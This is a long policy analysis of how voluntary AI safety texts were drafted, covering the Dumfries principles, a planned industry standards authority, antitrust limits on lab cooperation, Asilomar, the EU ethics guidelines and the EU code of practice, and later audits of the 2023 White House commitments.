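Ditchley's wording is almost certainly accurate. If it had collected signatures from the world's leading AI companies, it would have had every reason to announce them, but it mentions none. It also names people from the companies rather than the companies themselves, which is a weaker claim, because a finance chief or policy director can comment on a paragraph without board approval. Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Faisal's site, Paktechstan, is minor and would be weak evidence alone, but this report agrees with what the organisers wrote.

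It is harder to rule out that participants "agreed" to the text, since some probably did tell Ditchley that they were happy with it. But a private assurance is of very little use to outsiders, who can't find out which companies gave one or whether it covered all ten principles.

Ditchley's list of companies also differs from the accord's. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on both. Meta and Musk's xAI signed the accord, but Ditchley does not name them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign in Washington but later lent people to the Dumfries talks. Ditchley names no Chinese developer, even though it had brought Chinese participants into a discussion before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its list ends with "other major technology companies", so a missing name does not prove that a company stayed away or refused to take part.

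If one of the named companies released a model that concealed its reasoning from users, and a campaigner accused it of breaking the Dumfries principles, the company could reply that it never signed them. If the company were Meta, the campaigner couldn't even show that it took part. A company that let Ditchley use its name at a royal reception might still be embarrassed by the charge of hypocrisy, but it could survive many such charges.

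The campaigner would do better to quote what executives said under their own names. George Osborne of OpenAI said at the launch that AI companies have a duty to keep people in control at all times and to see that "safety sets the pace of progress". That goes further than any of the ten headings as a statement of OpenAI's own responsibility, and it refers to pace, which none of the headings mentions.

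### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While Ditchley was working on values, three of the same companies were planning a body to set technical standards. Hassabis proposed it publicly on 14 July, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He wanted the United States to create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

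Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then talked privately. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that they were under way before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two.

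On 24 September, the day of the state dinner at which the accord began, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead with the planned standards body without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three labs' plan for a federally supervised body stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A fuller Chinese summary of The Information's report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the labs to reach a consensus within the industry before the government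 did any more. Within a week, Zuckerberg and Huang were promoting a text of their own, and all three labs signed it. If 李's account is right, the accord looks more like a version that the industry's two best-connected sceptics could accept than the industry's first idea.

The planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US government's AI safety centre already does some of this work, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources for all of it.

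These tasks closely match the gaps in the accord, since the authority would write the standards that the accord's auditors lack and decide who is fit to audit. But the companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, and the authority may not exist until some time in 2027.

The working group had been discussing candidates to lead the planned standards body. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached all of them. Choosing people from both parties would help the body look independent, but it would not determine who votes on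 the body's standards.

By law, almost every American firm that trades shares for the public must join FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its rules. A Standards Authority modelled on FINRA but set up by three companies without the government would lack both that legal backing and a government supervisor. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Members might sign contracts that allow it to fine them, but a lab that disliked a fine could presumably resign.

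It is just as uncertain who would take part. 李 reports that the first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The authority could apply its standards to their models later if the models became capable enough, by criteria the authority would write. Meta would avoid some early expense, but it might later have to meet a threshold that three of its competitors had chosen. The organisers had not settled the membership rules, so they could still give Meta a vote.

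On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write the rules, which companies could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these labs and would gain from lighter rules, but his point holds regardless. Google could easily afford a testing requirement that costs ten million dollars, but the same requirement might put a small developer out of business.

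The same three companies and Microsoft had earlier founded another safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with the Forum raised a different doubt, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution. The press has reported little about the Standards Authority since late September, and the founders do not appear to have launched it by early December.

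### When rivals agree in private

Gomez's word "cartel" has a legal meaning. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. How they would treat AI safety talks depends on what the companies agree to do.

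| What rival labs do | Usual legal risk | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One announces a safety measure and another copies it | Low, if no agreement lies behind it | Amodei promises outside evaluators access to Anthropic, and Altman follows |
| They share information about dangers | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and product plans | The planned rules for reporting incidents |
| They write a technical standard | Moderate, and lower if the process is open and fair | The planned qualifications for auditors |
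| They agree how fast to develop or when to release | High | Proposed limits on the pace of AI progress |

Courts generally tolerate standard-setting because buyers gain when products are safe and work together, but they look at who controlled the vote. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The US Supreme Court held that the steel producers could be liable under the Sherman Act. A developer of open models could cite this case if it were shut out of the Standards Authority and then failed the Authority's tests.

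Good intentions do not make an agreement that limits competition lawful, either. In 1978 an American society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is bad for the public. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They could say that the danger is far greater, but relying on that would be legally risky.

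Amodei's proposals in September fell on both sides of this line. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he hoped the labs would establish common safety standards, which is fairly safe under antitrust law, and also "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which is not. He wanted the American and other democratic governments to help the labs coordinate. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which is true of anything OpenAI does alone.

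Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called it a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same. The commitment specifies who will act, what they will do and who will check it, which the Dumfries headings do not. Amodei made it in an essay, without a convenor or closed talks.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that by 19 September customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs argued that binding safety rules should come from governments, with public accountability, and did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*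 points out that no court has established the allegations. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and several executives making similar public statements in the same week is weak proof of one. Their lawyers could also look for evidence in the private talks about a standards body.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier against competitors, according to the same article. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which appeared in a publication far from Trump's politics, similarly calls the request a ruse. Even a friendly regulator could promise only that it would not sue, and private plaintiffs still could.

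Official guidance on collaboration between competitors is thin. The two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and in 2026 were collecting comments on a replacement. In its comment, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, linked clearer guidance to public safety. The Mercatus Center, a research centre with similar leanings, asked for more certainty about standards and safety testing in particular. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, did not seem worried about the labs in August. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in the supply of chips, power and construction. But he was speaking before several of those developers called for a slowdown.

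Felstead (2025) had already argued, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter labs from cooperating even when it would clearly do good. An article in Lawfare discusses safe harbours, rules that would protect defined kinds of cooperation from legal challenge. A safe harbour for safety testing seems easy to justify, but one for limits on the pace of AI development would be much harder to draft, because a clause that protects a sincere pause could also protect a deal that merely suits the market leaders.

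Competition law may also help explain the content of these texts. The accord contains no limit on pace, the Dumfries headings go no further than "prudence", and the reported plans for the Standards Authority cover testing, incidents and auditors. A cautious lawyer would have advised this approach, but so would Huang, for other reasons, and anyone who wanted Trump's signature. It is therefore impossible to tell from the texts how much legal advice influenced them.

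### The convenor as a witness

Ditchley is a reliable source on when the talks happened, what they were meant to achieve and which companies it was willing to name. The organisers write only of contributions and disclaim any regulatory purpose, which is especially believable because they would have had no motive to play down a signed agreement.

They are much less useful for judging how well the process went. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said that the gathering "would not have been possible" without the King's convening power. That may be true, but Arroyo needs both the King and the companies for the next meeting, and was unlikely to disclose that any company had blocked part of the text. Ditchley also promised confidentiality, so it cannot reveal who objected to what. Nobody seems to have leaked anything from the Dumfries talks, and the only public sign of disagreement there is the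 King's remark about it. By contrast, what is known about the Standards Authority comes from people who were willing to leak and may have wanted to help or hurt the plan.

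## Published drafts and votes: Asilomar, the EU ethics guidelines and the EU code of practice

Nobody has published the drafts of the White House accord or the Dumfries principles, but there is more public evidence of how some older texts were drafted. The organisers of a 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, explained how they chose their principles. The European Commission has twice published drafts of an AI text before the final version, so readers can check what changed.

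### Asilomar: a long list, two surveys and a threshold

The conference brought together AI researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. The organisers read existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how society should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of draft principles.
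3. Before the meeting they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and then revised the list heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the principles. They improved some, added several new ones and in some cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

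The final list had 23 principles. The organisers wrote the draft, as Zuckerberg did for the accord, but their guests could object to it before they travelled and had other people's reports to compare it with. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview* that the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals.

The timetable in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists two breakout sessions of two hours each, on the Friday and Saturday afternoons. A group that went through all 23 principles in those four hours would have had about ten minutes for each.

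It is hard to show how any one principle changed, because the institute's account includes neither the list that attendees first saw nor the versions that fell short of 90 per cent. The conference was also confidential enough that the organisers posted talks only with the speakers' approval. Outsiders can only look for signs of bargaining in the final wording. The safety principle, for example, requires AI systems to be safe and secure throughout their lifetime, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The last four words look as if they were added after an engineer pointed out that nobody knew how to verify a large neural network, but the organisers may have written them before anyone objected.

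### What a 90 per cent threshold removes

The number of people needed to block a principle depended on how many attended. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts attendance above 1,000, but Conn's list of the people in the group photograph and those who missed it has only about 150 names. If everyone on that list answered the survey, sixteen of them could defeat any principle.

About eighteen of the speakers in Conn's programme, including Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Musk, worked at least partly for technology companies or AI labs. That was enough people to block a principle if they all opposed it. Nothing suggests that they voted as a bloc, and in 2017 many of them disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous at all. Still, a principle that would cost the labs money needed support from some of the people who worked for them.

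The threshold also affects which version of a principle is adopted. Suppose one breakout group wrote that labs should publish their safety tests before releasing a system, and another wrote that labs should be open about safety where feasible. Two thirds of the 150 attendees prefer the first version, but only 120 would accept it, while 140 would accept the second. The weaker version therefore passes with 93 per cent support, and the stronger one fails with 80 per cent.

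A high voting threshold tends to remove items that a small group strongly opposes, and a precise duty is more likely to have such opponents than a general aim. Under the first Asilomar principle, as quoted in a California resolution on LegiScan, researchers should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, did not mind that this was vague. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo, which reported that the discussions had often been contentious. Lin was less comfortable with the wording of some principles. He asked who could object to the one on safety, and worried that the meaning of another, on making precautions "commensurate" with risk, would depend on how the risk was calculated.

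People also supported principles they partly disliked. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with a principle against assuming upper limits on what AI could do, but told the institute it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. So 90 per cent of voters can support a sentence and still disagree a good deal about what it means.

The threshold did not remove every controversial principle. Under one that survived, teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety. This addresses the dispute about racing more directly than anything in the accord. It may have been easier to pass because the Asilomar signatories were individuals, most of them researchers, who didn't commit their employers to anything. Companies would also have given up much less by leaving the race in 2017.

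An item can also be missing because its advocate wasn't at the meeting. Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics, complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the list required transparency only about harm that AI causes and about its use in judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system. The organisers had invited him to their 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, where he says he could have argued for a stronger principle. He later refused to sign the list because signing would mean accepting the omission.

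Hibbard's principle might have been rejected even if he had been invited. He expected many people to object that it would sacrifice competitive advantage, and sixteen objectors would have been enough to defeat it. The published list doesn't show whether the principle is missing because he wasn't invited or because people objected, and without the rejected versions nobody can tell whether such a principle ever came to a vote.

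Blue and Hogan's article also objects mainly to the guest list. They argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build AI set the terms of public debate about it. The institute opened the finished text for anyone to endorse, but people could only accept or reject it because 150 guests had already settled the wording. Nearly 2,300 people had endorsed it by the time of Gizmodo's report, including about 880 AI and robotics researchers.

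### The red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft that December, took comments and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, then publicly attacked the guidelines.

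Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two held workshops and proposed several *red lines*, including research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

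The two published versions support part of this account. The December draft's first chapter included, alongside the ethical principles, a section on "critical concerns" that covered identification without consent, covert AI, mass citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and possible longer-term dangers. The April version moved these subjects near the end, into a section of examples that began with AI's benefits for the climate, health and education. The move weakened the passage even where the wording stayed similar, because a company lawyer looking for limits would give more weight to a chapter on principles than to a list of examples.

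But the section was already headed "critical concerns" in the December draft, so the argument over calling them red lines had at least begun, and perhaps ended, before the public saw a draft. A reader who compared the two published versions without Metzinger's account would have noticed the move but missed the larger change.

The passage on long-term risks shrank as well. In December the group had named artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI as possible dangers, while noting that its members disagreed about them. In the April version it kept a short, general paragraph and moved the examples to a footnote, adding that many members considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Neither represented a company, though Floridi had recently been willing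 to join an ethics board at Google. If the report is right, this passage could have been cut without any pressure from the companies.

A threat to leave works well in a group like this one. The Commission wanted a text from the whole group, and it would have been embarrassing if a philosopher had resigned over science fiction just before publication. Metzinger could have made the same threat over the red lines, but he stayed and criticised the result afterwards.

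### Industry pressure and the replies to Metzinger

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, and three more from lobbying associations, which gave industry half the seats. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten represented consumer and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through an employee, a trade association and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

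Pachl also confirmed the main point of Metzinger's story. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Two members from different organisations gave similar accounts under their own names. That is better evidence than most of the reporting on the White House lunch, although both members were on the losing side.

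Others shared their view but had less direct knowledge. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, so he is not an independent witness. In February 2019 Christiane Woopen, who chaired a separate ethics group that advises the Commission, wrote to its president about "serious concerns" with the early work, according to Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019). She objected to the approach as a whole, not to the deletion of particular words.

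The campaign group Access Now, which had a seat, later said it had challenged the industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. The same article, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, notes that Access Now also takes money from technology companies. The Commission refused a request for the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders can't check whether any members had declared a conflict of interest.

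The final EU guidelines treat some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and advise developers not to go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's critics could cite this as their best reply to *AI at the service of society*, his slides for the European Parliament, where he wrote that there were no non-negotiable red lines any more (Metzinger, 2019). The group kept the idea that some things are off limits but removed the list of them. That is a loss, because a company can easily persuade itself that its product respects human dignity, whereas a rule against scoring citizens leaves much less room for argument.

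Metzinger describes the EU guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of but also as the best text in the world on the subject, in an extract from his newspaper article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Klöver and Fanta found much of the text remarkably concrete, such as the request that developers assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build a system. So the industry members accepted much detailed advice while resisting a short list of prohibitions.

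Some of those prohibitions soon came back. In June 2019 the same expert group, with the same share of industry members, recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It does not cover military systems, so the prohibition on weapons never returned. The companies may have been defending the principle that prohibitions should come from legislators rather than a voluntary text, or they may have lost the argument later in parliament, where they had no seats.

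### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Act also led to the best-documented drafting process so far. It imposes duties on companies that provide *general-purpose* AI models, which can do many different tasks, and heavier duties on companies whose models pose *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Act is vague about how companies should carry out these duties and that the code supplies the details. A model falls under the heavier rules if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, but the Commission can also designate an equally capable model that used fewer. This power addresses the objection that a rival could escape a threshold by building a smaller model.

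The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Nearly 1,000 people from model providers, other businesses, academia and civil society groups attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024.

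| Stage | Date | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | Closed September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Due by 30 March |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None; the text was final |

The counts come from the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. This was more time than the White House timetable allowed, but a charity with one policy officer would still find the deadline difficult.

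Unusually, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) follows many of its measures with boxes of open questions, which the chairs asked readers to answer. These boxes show where the drafters were already unsure before most companies had commented, so a reader following the changes can judge whether a later one was a surprise.

### The list of systemic risks

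In the first draft, signatories had to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs asked which other risks they should add first.

The list of mandatory risks shrank to four in the third draft, and the final code kept the same four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry and was listed as one possible source of loss of control. A year later it was the main concern of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

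Discrimination remained in the second draft, but in the third the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks that companies might consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested in March 2025 that a code could not narrow a law in this way. The final version partly addressed their objection. It requires companies to follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every company must assess.

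The best argument for the change is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, whereas even a small, simple program can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a single model that screens applicants for thousands of employers could spread one bias much further than any small program. The first draft required the developer of that model to examine the problem, while the final code requires this only if the developer's own process identifies the bias as a systemic risk.

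### External evaluation

Under the first draft, signatories would commit to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", following any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The draft did not define how much testing was sufficient, and the wider commitment applied only "as appropriate", so a company could have argued that very little testing was appropriate for its model.

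By the third draft, models with systemic risk needed outside assessment by default, with stated exceptions, and the final code keeps that approach. A company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched early for evaluators and found none. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search. A company that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

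This provision grew stronger, because a company can now skip outside testing only if it qualifies for an exception. But both exceptions have weaknesses. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every two months could use the first one often. To use the second, a company could make its public call unattractive with low fees and strict secrecy, then report that no qualified evaluator had applied.

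The European Commission's first draft already contained the ideas behind both exceptions. The preamble to its safety rules says that comprehensive measures are less necessary when a new model resembles ones that companies have already deployed safely. One of the draft's open questions is how the code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. Companies may have lobbied for the exceptions on these grounds, but if so, they were lobbying people who were already inclined to agree.

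### Publishing the safety reports

Companies had most reason to object to the measure on publication. The first draft would have had signatories publish their safety framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risks, and their safety report on each model. They could black out passages that would increase those risks or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In a box in the draft, the chairs asked how burdensome publication would be and whether they could design the measure to make it less so.

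Under the final code, signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive information, and they need not publish a model report for a model that is similar to, or safer than, an earlier one. The third draft introduced this limit to what is necessary.

This is a clear weakening. A company needed a reason to black out a page under the first draft, but under the final code a researcher who wants to see the page has to explain why publishing it is necessary, which is difficult for someone who hasn't read it.

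The first draft gives cost, commercial secrecy and the danger of helping attackers as the likely reasons. The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to remove instructions for making a pathogen, but a poor one for withholding the results of a test for deception. When Google agreed to sign in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, still warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

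The full reports do still go to the AI Office, so the companies did not escape scrutiny altogether.

### Complaints of unequal access

The European Commission invited model providers to special workshops with the chairs, which would let them contribute at each stage of the drafting "in addition to their participation in the plenary". Other participants could contribute through the large meetings, the working groups and written comments, but had no similar small-group workshops with the chairs. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, describes the organisation's participation in all four working groups and its comments on several drafts.

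In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access and had led to a weaker code. The complaint is partly about the law, because the Commission was following a distinction in the AI Act. The Act allows the AI Office to invite all the providers to participate in drawing up the code, whereas civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

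The chairs wrote in each draft that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. They also had practical reasons for meeting the providers separately. Only a few companies train models of this kind, and they know things about testing and security that outsiders don't. An engineer is also unlikely to describe a weakness in her company's defences at an online meeting of a thousand people, including her competitors.

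That argument justifies private meetings about technical facts, but it is weaker for meetings about how much a company should publish, because the public has at least as much at stake in that question as the providers. Publishing an agenda and a short summary of each workshop's arguments with the next draft would have placed little burden on the companies and made the complaint much easier to assess.

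### Who signed, and who did not

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and the French company Mistral AI. Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show its compliance with the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. In July 2025 the company said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

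Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that month that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Any provider could sign the EU code by filling in a form, so Meta is a clear holdout, unlike Microsoft and Amazon at the White House lunch. No well-known Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either.

Kaplan's second objection is easier to test than the first. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not explicitly require outside evaluators in every case, and the code goes further on that point. The code is voluntary, however, and companies may comply with the Act in other ways. Meta could still reasonably fear that the regulator would come to treat the code as the minimum.

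The code's list of signatories looks rather different from the accord's. Amazon and Microsoft signed the code, which is longer and more demanding than the one-page accord they did not sign. Meta refused to sign the code and a year later drafted the American accord. Cohere signed the code too, although Gomez objected a year later to the big labs' plan for a standards body. Thirteen people from outside the companies had written the code, which perhaps made it more acceptable to a smaller firm. But Cohere also needed a way to comply with the Act, and signing was the simplest.

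For the same reason, these 21 signatures do not prove that a demanding text can also attract many signatories. Companies that reject the code still have to obey the AI Act, whereas rejecting the accord would have left them with no duties under it. Many of the 21 also do not build models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not currently apply to them. Among the developers of the most capable models, the code covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and, for safety only, xAI.

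### What refusing costs

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Signatories, but not companies that refused to sign, also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that hasn't signed the code should explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and it may receive more requests for information. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to compare its measures with the code's anyway. A refusal matters less to the drafters as a result, because the code still influences the firm that rejected it.

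The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against any provider until 2 August 2026. It had also told signatories that it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith during that first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

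In December 2026 these powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge whether Meta was unwise to refuse. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was against Musk's platform X and came two years after the case opened. If an AI case moved at the same speed, one opened on the first possible day against a firm that had not signed would reach a decision in August 2028.

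### Who moved the text

Comparing the drafts of the code does not establish who was responsible for the changes. Several parties wanted a lighter code in the spring of 2025. The providers had their own workshops, and in April the American government urged the Commission to drop or rewrite the code. European start-ups feared the cost, and the chairs had to keep the code within the limits of a law. Any of them, alone or together, could have brought about the change in publication.

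Researchers could narrow this down by comparing the 354 responses to the first draft, and who sent each one, with the clauses that changed in the second. If providers alone had asked for summaries instead of full reports, their influence would be the most likely explanation for that change. If universities had also asked for summaries, the explanation would be much less clear. The comparison would miss anything a company told a chair in a workshop, and a chair might have made the change without reading any of the responses.

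The published drafts also stop too early. The chairs released three in four months, then none between March and July 2025, when the remaining disputes had to be settled. The expert group's red lines had disappeared before any draft was public, so comparing the published drafts doesn't reveal their removal.

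## Audits of what signatories did afterwards

Researchers and campaigners have checked, months or years later, whether companies followed through on the promises they made to the White House in 2023, the safety commitments they made in Seoul in 2024, and an accord on elections from February 2024. Only the Seoul text gave companies a deadline for producing something, so comparing the three gives some idea of what precise wording achieves.

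### Eight promises to the White House

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House and told them they were responsible for making their products safe. Officials then negotiated a list of promises with the companies, and President Joe Biden announced it on 21 July. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined by then, making seven signatories. Neither side published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed which line.

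Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first promises, made in July 2023, covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without the change, a company like Salesforce, which was nowhere near building a stronger model than GPT-4, could have signed without taking on any obligations.

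The companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, which engineers call *red-teaming*
- share information about dangers
- protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- do research on risks to society
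- apply AI to society's greatest challenges

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House had no deadlines and nobody to check compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the companies two years later. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each tied to an excerpt from the text. A company got a point for an item if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt describes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

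| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% |
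| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53 per cent. These figures come from the study's item-by-item table. Its text gives 37 per cent for both Palantir and Scale AI, but only the table's figures produce the overall average.

The scores also varied widely from one promise to another:

| Promise | Average score |
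|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
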